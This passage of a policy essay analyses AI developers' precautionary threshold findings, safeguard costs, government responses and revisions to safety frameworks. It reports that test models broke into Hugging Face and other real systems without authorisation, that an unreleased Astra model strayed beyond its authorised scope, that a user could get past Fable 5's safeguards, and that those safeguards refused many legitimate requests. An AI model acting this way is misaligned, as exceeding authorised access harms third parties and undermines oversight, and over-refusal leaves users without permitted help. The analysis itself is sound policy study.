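But a cry-wolf problem can also arise inside a company. At OpenAI, for example, the staff who weigh the test results only advise the leadership. An executive who has approved safeguards for ten models in a row, without learning whether any of the models needed them, is in a similar position to the student told to salt the roads on 56 nights out of 60, and might start to second-guess the advice. There seems to be no research on whether this has happened at AI companies, and it would be hard to study from outside.

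Safeguards are also more burdensome than most of the precautions in these studies. Sheltering from a tornado may take a few minutes, while a company has to maintain its safeguards for as long as it offers the model. People may tire more quickly of a precaution that keeps costing them money, so the tornado studies could understate the effect of false alarms.

Breznitz found that volunteers lost more of their fear when the new threat resembled the cancelled one, so withdrawing a finding about biological weapons would probably weaken the response to the next biology finding more than to the next one about cyberattacks. Volunteers also lost more fear when the cancelled threat had seemed likely. This supports labelling precautionary findings clearly, because a company that said only that it couldn't rule out a danger has less to retract.

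The timing of the explanation may matter too. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that transparency can reduce scepticism, but Breznitz found that explanations did not restore lost credibility. Both can be true if transparency works best before anything has gone wrong, because Breznitz's volunteers learned the reason only after he had cancelled the threat. A developer could apply this by stating, when it makes a finding, what evidence would lead it to withdraw the finding.

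### Expiry dates for findings

A developer could also give each precautionary finding an expiry date. On that date, the developer would have to confirm the finding, withdraw it, or renew it and describe any new evidence. The safeguards should stay in place until the developer withdraws the finding. If they ended automatically, the developer could remove them by doing nothing.

A 90-day limit would work well for cyberattacks. OpenAI resolved its finding about Astra in 25 days, well within that limit. A renewal would also be informative, because the company would have to explain what its testers had tried and why the answer was still unclear.

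Choosing a time limit is harder for biology. If Anthropic had set a six-month limit when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the finding would have expired that November, three months before the results of the laboratory trial came out, and Anthropic would have had to renew it without the most useful evidence. A one-year limit would have allowed time for the results, but they were too imprecise to settle the question, and Anthropic had released several stronger models by then.

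A tight deadline could also lead a company to withdraw a finding on thin evidence because the safeguards were expensive, or to confirm it because that takes less work than ruling the capability out. Outsiders would then see a resolved finding and might trust it more than the evidence justified.

In biology, a deadline for a study would make more sense than a deadline for a verdict on one model. The company could promise to publish a particular trial's results by a certain date, and say in advance which results would count for or against the finding. If the trial showed that an older model had not helped novices, despite passing the quick tests, the company would have a reason to doubt what those tests implied about its newer models. A researcher on the laboratory trial has proposed running a trial about every six months, which would provide regular dates for these deadlines.

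Companies could still renew every finding in the same words. The airline threat level stayed at orange for about four years, and if officials had been required to renew it every six months, they might have done so each time. But an outsider could have counted the renewals and asked what new evidence supported each one. A company that had renewed a finding four times without running a new study would find it harder to keep calling its safeguards provisional.

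## Do AI threshold findings still change what companies and governments do?

Threshold findings still lead AI developers to pay for safeguards and pause risky work. Examples of governments or rival companies acting because of one are much harder to find. Politics, competition and thin evidence explain most of their inaction better than fatigue does, though outsiders may have grown tired of hearing that a company cannot rule something out.

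### What Anthropic did

Anthropic built its biology classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard and counts them among its policy's successes. It expected them to add only "moderate" computing costs. When it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to a model's weights. To limit how fast data could leave its systems, Anthropic first had to work out where the data was going, which was a side benefit.

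Most of this work must have come before the finding, because Anthropic decided to use the safeguards before it finished assessing Claude Opus 4. The prospect of reaching a threshold therefore seems to have changed the company's behaviour more than the finding did.

The safeguards also had a large gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biology classifiers did not run on the platforms that Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and logging of flagged conversations.

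Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that other similar problems existed.

This looks like an oversight rather than a sign that staff had stopped taking the threshold seriously. Still, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. An outsider who judged the Opus 4 finding by the safeguards Anthropic had announced would have overestimated its effect.

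### What OpenAI did about Astra

OpenAI's response to Astra is harder to interpret because the company was dealing with two problems at once. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, some of its other models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The finding about Astra, which was not involved in that incident, followed on August 7.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response to both, and OpenAI gave a further account on September 1. The table separates the two as far as those accounts allow. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

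| What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Paused frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet | The incident |
| Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | The incident, according to the September account |
| Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | The August 7 finding |
| Monitored all use of Astra that involved tools | The August 7 finding |
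| Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28 | Unclear; OpenAI mentioned both |
| Limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers | The confirmed finding |

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The finding accounts for only part of that increase, because OpenAI also monitors training and testing that involve tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6-Sol. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity. Companies make precautionary findings on the same principle, but with much more time to rule out the danger.

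The finding delayed Astra by at most 27 days, since OpenAI released it on September 3. A spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) said that OpenAI had paused everything after the incident and then taken extra time to make sure the launch was safe.

The finding had a larger effect on the terms of the release. OpenAI hopes to make a lot of money selling AI to people who defend computer systems, and those customers were the most likely to want the features it held back. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. It also extended its monitoring to outside customers whenever Astra uses tools, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called "significant compute cost".

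Companies have taken equally major steps without a threshold finding. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. In the spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, partly because Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* that OpenAI scrapped the release of a newer Astra model in late September because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope.

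Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer's pauses but said the industry needs predictable, verifiable slowdowns rather than "ad hoc decisions" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Thresholds are supposed to provide that predictability. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before the model had harmed anyone, rather than waiting for an incident.

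### Anthropic's weak case to outsiders

Anthropic had intended its thresholds to persuade others too. In February 2026 it admitted that they had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, and that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for industry-wide action.

Anthropic could apply the safeguards itself despite the doubt. It was much harder to ask competitors to pay for the same safeguards, or governments to require them, on evidence that had not convinced Anthropic.

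Anthropic also said its policy was under strain because the political climate had turned against regulation and because one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. On safeguards, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that nobody can currently protect a model's weights against the most capable states if those states make stealing them a top priority. Anthropic was announcing a rewritten policy at the time, so it had a reason to stress the old one's problems, but its admission about its own evidence was embarrassing enough to be believable.

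Some of the plan worked. Other developers adopted similar frameworks, and some later built biology classifiers of their own. California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring developers to publish frameworks. But the first frameworks spread well before any developer reported that a model might have reached a threshold, so the companies that adopted them were following another developer's commitment rather than responding to a finding.

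### How the US government responded

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". By May 2026, his administration was considering government reviews of powerful models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, attributes the change to Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic had no formal cybersecurity threshold for that model.

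On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to review their most advanced models. The order is voluntary, and its text rules out mandatory licensing, as Tech Policy Press reported. The administration still intervened in several model releases over the following weeks. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* gives much of the chronology.

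| Model | What the developer said about cybersecurity | What the administration did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No formal threshold | Opposed expanding access from about 50 companies to 120 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic said it was being "deliberately more conservative" with Fable 5 | Imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off both models for all customers until July |
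| GPT-5.6-Sol, June 2026 | High but not Critical | Asked OpenAI to limit the first release to trusted partners |
| Astra, August and September 2026 | Critical, first as a precaution and then confirmed | Reviewed the model by agreement with OpenAI |

Officials took their most drastic action over Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly after Amazon told them how a user could get round the safeguards. If they had been following the developers' labels, we would expect the strongest response to Astra. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials also had OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6-Sol, approving access customer by customer.

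This doesn't show that officials ignored the Astra finding. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI had already told the administration it planned to delay the model, so there was less for the government to demand. If so, the finding led the company to act first. The review may also have been demanding, but outsiders can't tell because the White House does not plan to publish its review framework, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

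The administration also uses its own classified benchmarks to decide which models the framework covers. It had spent months preparing the framework before it briefed companies in the same week that OpenAI made its finding, so the finding cannot have been the reason for creating it.

Members of Congress also acted before the finding, introducing the AI Kill Switch Act in July after the Hugging Face incident. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their models. Representative Ted Lieu argued for passing it this year, pointing to models that had already broken into other companies' systems, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by his office.

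### What rival developers did

OpenAI described its preparations for models with High biology capability in June 2025, a month after Anthropic activated ASL-3. OpenAI explained the timing by saying that its own models were approaching its own threshold, so it might well have done the same if Anthropic had announced nothing.

A week after OpenAI's finding on Astra, Anthropic published a risk report and said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented the two companies as publicly diverging, but Anthropic disclosed at the end of August that it had also paused some training, though because of its own incidents.

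On September 1, the day OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, Anthropic released updated Fable and Mythos models whose safeguards interrupted users less often. Customers had complained that the earlier versions refused too many legitimate requests. Anthropic said the safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

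A more accurate filter would also interrupt people less, so fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean weaker protection. But there is little sign that OpenAI's finding made Anthropic more cautious. Both companies were preparing to go public, and a company that slows down alone risks losing customers to the other. One analyst told Axios that if the other leading companies slowed down and Anthropic did not, Anthropic would probably be the first to build AI with general human-level abilities.

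### Accusations of hype

People accused AI developers of exaggerating danger long before there were capability thresholds. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text-generating model called GPT-2 and withheld the full version, citing the risk that people would use it for spam and fake news. Some researchers said the company was seeking publicity and making the model harder to study. OpenAI called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure, released larger versions in stages, and published the full model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. People still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, although OpenAI had claimed only that misuse was a risk.

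The charge today is that the warnings are a business strategy. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture here means using fear to win rules that only a large company can easily follow. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration on many issues, according to The Decoder.

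Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for turning the public against AI. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that burden the leading companies and spare smaller ones, such as exemptions for companies below a certain revenue. He blamed the public's hostility on "a crisis of trust" and said the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

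Some of the doubters have a financial stake in AI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, warned ministers in September against messages driven by fear. Some of Anthropic's own investors wanted Amodei to talk less about doom, although another told Axios that the warnings were credible (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The day after OpenAI confirmed the Astra finding, Sam Altman condemned both the use of "doomerism" to gain power and optimism that ignores the risks.

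A warning may be true even if the company issuing it benefits. It is more credible if the company also made sacrifices it could have avoided, as OpenAI did with Astra by holding back features that customers wanted and spending heavily on monitoring. It deserves more suspicion if the company uses it only to ask the government to restrict others. Sacks's complaint in 2025 was mainly about state regulation, which he blamed Anthropic for encouraging, and it did not depend on disputing any particular test result.

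### Fatigue or something else?

Fatigue from repeated findings doesn't explain the overall pattern of responses outside Anthropic. If it did, we would expect a strong response at first that then weakened. Anthropic's account suggests that even the early findings did little to build agreement about the risks, and the government became more active in 2026, while the number of unresolved findings was growing. Fatigue could still have limited what officials did, since they might have done more if earlier findings had been clearer.

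Politics explains the timing better. Vance dismissed safety concerns three months before the first precautionary finding. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says that Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on May 21, 2026, but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. PBS quotes Trump as saying he postponed it because he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, an argument that someone who believed every finding could also have made.

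Companies have added to the political pressure. Axios reported that Leading the Future, a political fund focused on AI, had raised more than $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It also reported that Anthropic's rivals were backing groups that oppose a patchwork of state laws. When a company issues warnings while its president funds such a campaign, officials may reasonably wonder how much regulation the company wants.

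Competition probably explains rival developers' behavior better than politics does. Even a rival that completely believed OpenAI's finding would fall behind if it slowed down alone, and it could reasonably argue that Astra's abilities were weak evidence of what its own models could do.

Thin evidence also matters, and it is easy to confuse with fatigue. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and did not think it "adequately supports its conclusion". METR learned little about the overall risk from the report's staff survey, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions. Outsiders may get fewer chances to check such claims. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers while it made sure US systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI,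 Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

Officials responded when they had concrete evidence, such as the flaws that Mythos Preview found or Amazon's report about Fable 5. This suggests that the biology findings had little influence because their evidence was weak, not because there had been too many of them. Better studies could fix weak evidence, but they would help much less if officials had stopped listening.

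This argument relies on the order of events, not on any measurement of trust. Sacks and Huang are prominent, but we can't infer from their opinions how a typical official reacts when a company announces that it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. A survey experiment could test officials' reactions directly. Researchers could give officials the same finding with strong or weak evidence, and tell half of each group about a long series of earlier unresolved findings. If hearing about the series made officials less willing to act even when the evidence was strong, fatigue would be a real problem.

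## Do precautionary findings lead developers to redefine thresholds?

Precautionary findings contributed to at least one major policy rewrite, but they don't explain most of developers' changes. Anthropic partly blamed ambiguous test results when it replaced its policy in February 2026, but it has barely altered the weapons threshold behind most of its precautionary findings. It has mainly rewritten harder thresholds that its models were approaching, and in November 2026 it said it had met one of those anyway.

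### Why a developer might want a different threshold

A developer that keeps paying for safeguards without ever showing that a model needs them may want to weaken the safeguards or raise the threshold to save money. If cost were the main pressure, we would expect changes to follow precautionary findings and to affect the thresholds and safeguards involved in those findings. We would also expect developers to drop the most expensive safeguards first.

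A precautionary finding also means that the same threshold can't trigger new protections later. Once Anthropic had applied ASL-3 to its best models, only a higher threshold could require it to do anything new, and the higher thresholds called for protections that nobody had built. A developer under this pressure is likely to leave the threshold it has reached unchanged and rewrite the one above it, probably not long before a model reaches it.

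If a test is saturated, meaning every new model gets top marks, the developer needs another way to define or measure the capability. We would then expect developers to reword the thresholds that relied on saturated tests, but the new wording could be stricter or looser than the old.

Finally, a developer may worry about losing customers to rivals that don't take the same precautions. It could then keep its description of the danger but change what it promises to do about it. If developers change their promises for this reason, the new ones would depend on what other companies do, probably in every domain at once.

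Developers also learn from experience, and some of their early thresholds were guesses. Revisions based on what they learn should raise some thresholds and lower others, including some that no model is close to reaching.

### Anthropic's eight revisions

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023. In the table, "looser" means that fewer models would trigger safeguards or that Anthropic has promised to do less, and "stricter" means the opposite.

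| Version | Old text | New text | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Autonomous replication triggers ASL-3 | It triggers more testing | Threshold | Looser |
| 2.0 | No threshold for AI research | A threshold for models that can "significantly advance AI development" | Threshold | Stricter |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No threshold for helping state weapons programmes | A threshold for substantial help to "moderately resourced" ones | Threshold | Stricter |
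| 2.1 | Define the next safety level's tests in advance | Reconsider all thresholds when upgrading safeguards | Procedure | Looser |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It excludes all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Safeguard | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could do an entry-level researcher's whole job | It could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | Threshold | Looser |
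| 3.0 | Anthropic must meet the required safeguards at higher levels | It plans some safeguards and recommends others to the whole industry | Safeguard | Looser |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Two years' progress in one | Double the pace expected without AI's help, or AI able to replace all research staff | Threshold | Mixed |
| 3.2, April 2026 | An independent trust has no power to order outside reviews | It can request them | Oversight | Stricter |
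| 3.3, May 2026 | "Significantly help" make weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Replace rare experts in making weapons at least as bad as COVID-19 | Threshold | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Double the pace expected without AI's help | Also double the fastest sustained pace seen without it | Threshold | Looser |

Anthropic made the first three revisions before its first precautionary finding. In October 2024, it explained that it had chosen the replication threshold to have some threshold in place while it worked out which threats mattered. It also loosened several testing rules. It extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six and dropped a requirement for a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale.

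Anthropic had struggled to follow its rules on testing intervals and margins. It disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late and had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the required margin. It argued that longer intervals would allow better tests and that nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence. Whether or not those arguments are sound, a developer can loosen a rule because it is awkward to follow, even when no model has come near a threshold.

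The March 2025 revision made the policy stricter in one way by adding a threshold for helping state weapons programmes. It also split the AI research threshold into two levels, one for doing an entry-level researcher's job and one for dramatically speeding up AI development. But Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Under that promise, it would have needed tests for the next level when it applied ASL-3 about seven weeks later. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities do not fall into neat levels, and that reviewing all the thresholds together was more practical.

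Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The security standard already did not require protection against the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 also excluded other sophisticated insiders, such as an employee who plans a theft alone. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the safeguards than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

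These dates don't rule out that precautionary findings had some influence. Anthropic had already largely decided to use ASL-3 on its next top model when it changed the insider rule, so it knew it would soon have to meet the standard.

### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 removed the entry-level researcher threshold, which Anthropic had found hard to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6. The new threshold, the ability to double the pace of AI progress, was much closer to the higher of the two research thresholds from 2025. Anthropic added that it might make sense to introduce "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with less demanding safeguards, which roughly describes the threshold it had removed.

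Anthropic kept much of the protection tied to the entry-level threshold when it removed the threshold. It already had the required security, and version 3.0 moved much of the required risk analysis to a separate threshold for AI systems with enough access and independence to plausibly sabotage the company's work. Anthropic promised to describe those systems and its monitoring of them in regular risk reports, so a model no longer had to match a junior researcher before Anthropic published the analysis.

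The bigger change was to Anthropic's promises. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. In version 3.0, it separated the safeguards it planned to provide by itself from a more ambitious set it recommended for the whole industry. It wrote of the more ambitious set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

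For automated research, the industry recommendations differ greatly from Anthropic's own plan. The recommendations include security roughly equal to the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to stop even well-funded attackers, and protection against malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive. Anthropic's plan consists of ambitious security research, detailed logs of AI development, tests of its models' behaviour, better internal attacks on its safeguards, and published reports. Anthropic narrowed its protection against insiders for ASL-3 in 2025. The industry recommendations include such protection for a much more powerful system, but Anthropic has not promised to provide it unilaterally.

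It also stopped listing the exact controls that future models would need. Instead, a developer should make "a strong argument" that its safeguards are adequate. This lets a company adopt better safeguards devised after the policy was written, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to point to a missing control as a broken promise.

Anthropic blamed a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it was changing its promises in anticipation of a problem with its rivals.

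The current policy still requires Anthropic to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. In a close race with at least one careless company, neither condition is met, so Anthropic can choose to pause, as version 3.1 made clear, but does not have to.

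### A new definition of new weapons

The basic weapons threshold has changed little, but Anthropic has rewritten the higher one, which covers help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could significantly help a team, such as one with moderate resources and expert support, make and use a weapon with damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Version 3.3 requires the model to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that currently makes such weapons hard to develop. A well-funded team should be able to use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, from designing the weapon through to using it. But the weapon now only needs to be capable of damage comparable to COVID-19's.

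A model that greatly helped with one step but was useless at the others might have crossed the old threshold but would probably not cross the new one. A model that could guide a team through the whole process of making a weapon about as bad as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one. Anthropic said the change would "better track the threat model of concern".

### How fast is dramatic acceleration?

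The automated research threshold has gone through the most versions. In version 3.0, "compress two years" of progress could mean either doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate at which AI improves. Version 3.1 uses the second test, which is usually harder to meet because twice as much research effort need not produce twice as much progress.

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined improvement is ninefold. Over two normal years, it is 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling the pace means making that 81-fold improvement in one year, rather than an 18-fold improvement (2 × 9).

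Under version 3.1, a model could also cross the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost. On its updates page, Anthropic called the revision minor and said it did not significantly change the policy. In the policy itself, Anthropic acknowledged "some substantive changes", meant to bring the wording closer to what it had intended.

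In July 2026, version 3.4 added a condition to the doubling test. Progress must still be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, but it must now also be twice the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.

Suppose that models improved by 10 points a year on some scale before AI tools mattered much. Human research then slows to a pace that would yield only 5 points a year, but AI tools bring the total back to 10. That is double the pace without AI, so it meets version 3.1's doubling test, but version 3.4 would require 20 points a year. Anthropic also now requires that continued progress seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas the old text said only that it "could lead" to it.

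Both changes make the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic made them because it wanted the threshold to identify the start of a runaway process in which AI rapidly improves AI. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, overall progress might stay steady.

The new test took effect on July 8, when Anthropic was already close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of July 15. METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold".

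Zinner (2026) explains how narrow the gap was in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, and METR calculated that figures in the private version implied 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

Others disagreed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. It also reports METR's broader estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Because the best estimate is so close to 2, the choice of baseline can determine whether the threshold counts as crossed.

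Anthropic soon changed its own answer. On November 2, it warned potential investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that model did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. On November 10, Anthropic said in a second amendment that it had determined it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

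Anthropic did not say that any existing model had reached the threshold, so this isn't quite a confirmed finding. The policy lets the company count acceleration that it "expects", so it can act before the results show up in finished models. But as Zinner points out, the public can't see enough of the forecasts to check them, and the filing doesn't specify the future models or how much acceleration Anthropic expects.

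The practical consequences are also unclear. The policy defines a model as "highly capable" if it crosses the automated research threshold. For these models, it requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, and sometimes a delay. Anthropic says it has met the threshold but its newest released model has not, so those rules may not yet apply. Anthropic was still working out the implications when it filed the amendment.

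Version 3.4 was still the latest policy when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is also planning a separate policy framework on how quickly AI development should proceed.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, three months before its first precautionary finding. The original version from December 2023 had four risk levels, and OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The new version kept only the High and Critical levels. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of areas for further research.

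The weapons thresholds changed as well. In 2023, a model that helped an expert develop a new threat could be rated High. The 2025 text covers experts developing new threats only at the Critical level, and only if the threats are highly dangerous. The threshold for novices becomes easier to reach as models improve, because the baseline is fixed at the tools of 2021 and doesn't rise as people gain access to other AI systems.

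The most controversial addition lets OpenAI reduce its own requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 policy had allowed for something similar. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another company's recklessness made Anthropic's own contribution to the risk small, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to act. Both companies had prepared for careless competitors before either made a precautionary finding.

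In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again. The announcement came soon after both the Hugging Face break-in and the finding about Astra, so the timing doesn't show which prompted the rewrite. OpenAI had not changed the definition of Critical by September 1, when it used the existing wording to confirm the Astra finding.

Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in February and September 2025. In the February version, the company said it might adopt the framework's protocols only if other developers adopted similar ones. The September version, which followed the company's two alerts, added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. This addition is some evidence against the idea that the alerts made the company want fewer obligations.

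### Do the findings explain the changes?

The best evidence that precautionary findings lead developers to redefine thresholds is that Anthropic cited the ambiguity of its thresholds as a reason for the February 2026 rewrite. That is close to an admission that unresolved findings weakened its commitment to the old system. But Anthropic also gave other reasons, and did not say how much each one mattered.

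Elsewhere, cost and uncertainty seem to have had less influence than the theory predicts. Anthropic has applied its basic weapons safeguards to 16 models without resolving a single finding, yet it still promises to "maintain or improve" those protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the first ones. We would expect the policy to weaken here if paying for unproven safeguards were the main pressure. A company may find it easier to keep promising safeguards it has already built than to promise new ones.

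Pressure from the next level up fits the record better. In 2026, Anthropic loosened its commitments to safeguards it had not yet built and repeatedly rewrote the thresholds that would have required them. Concern about rivals explains why the February rewrite affected promises in several domains at once. Anthropic's chief executive acknowledges this concern more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real" but argues that companies also copy one another's good practices, partly to attract staff.

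Saturated tests probably contributed to the changes in the automated research threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity perspective, notes that the company's best task-based tests for this threshold had saturated. Measuring the pace of progress across many models is a reasonable alternative, but it led to three definitions of the threshold in less than five months.

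The timing of Anthropic's threshold revisions looks suspicious, but it is weak evidence that precautionary findings prompted them. Anthropic released about 15 models in the year to October 2026, or one every three or four weeks. Almost any revision in that period would have come shortly before or after a release, and many of those releases involved close judgements. Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after publishing the Opus 4.6 report. It rewrote the new-weapons threshold shortly before a difficult judgement about Mythos 5, and made the automated research threshold harder to meet one week before the date at which METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed it.

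The number of revisions is also weak evidence of an effect. Anthropic made three in the 20 months before its first precautionary finding and five in the 18 months after it. If the eight revisions had been spread at random over the whole period, at least five would have come after the finding about 32% of the time. The later revisions are also related, because versions 3.1 and 3.4 both repaired a definition introduced in version 3.0. Anthropic made no revisions in the first nine months after the Opus 4 finding, while it continued to flag new models.

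Two decisions suggest that developers don't always move a threshold to avoid reaching it. OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical under the existing definition, even though the company was already rewriting its framework and could have tried to change the definition first. Anthropic made the automated research threshold harder to meet, but said four months later that it had met the threshold.

Both decisions are imperfect tests. Astra's cyberattacks gave OpenAI much clearer evidence than Anthropic has had about biological weapons, so OpenAI had less room to argue about the wording. Anthropic made its announcement in a prospectus, where a company can face legal trouble for leaving out an important risk. It might have been slower to announce this in a policy update.

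With only three developers and about a dozen revisions to compare, we can rule out only the simplest theories. Developers rewrote thresholds before making any precautionary findings and left some thresholds nearly unchanged after many, so such findings are neither necessary nor sufficient for a rewrite. It is much harder to separate the effect of repeated uncertain findings from the effect of increasingly capable models, because the improvements that make a capability hard to rule out also bring models closer to the next threshold. The developers also read one another's policies, so similar changes at two companies may have a single origin.

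## How can an outsider tell recalibration from moving the goalposts?

Recalibration changes a threshold so that it tracks the intended danger better, for reasons that would hold whichever models the change affected. Goalpost-moving means changing a threshold because a model has reached it, or is about to, and the consequences are unwelcome. The two differ in motive, which outsiders can't observe, but they can see when a threshold was changed, how the change was worded and what burdens it imposed. Medical researchers, health officials and central bankers have all been accused of changing a standard at a convenient moment, and their cases suggest what to look for in an AI developer's revisions.

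### Clinical trials that switched outcomes

Before a clinical trial starts, researchers are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year. If they choose outcomes after seeing the data, they can report only the favorable ones, and a chance result may look like a real effect.

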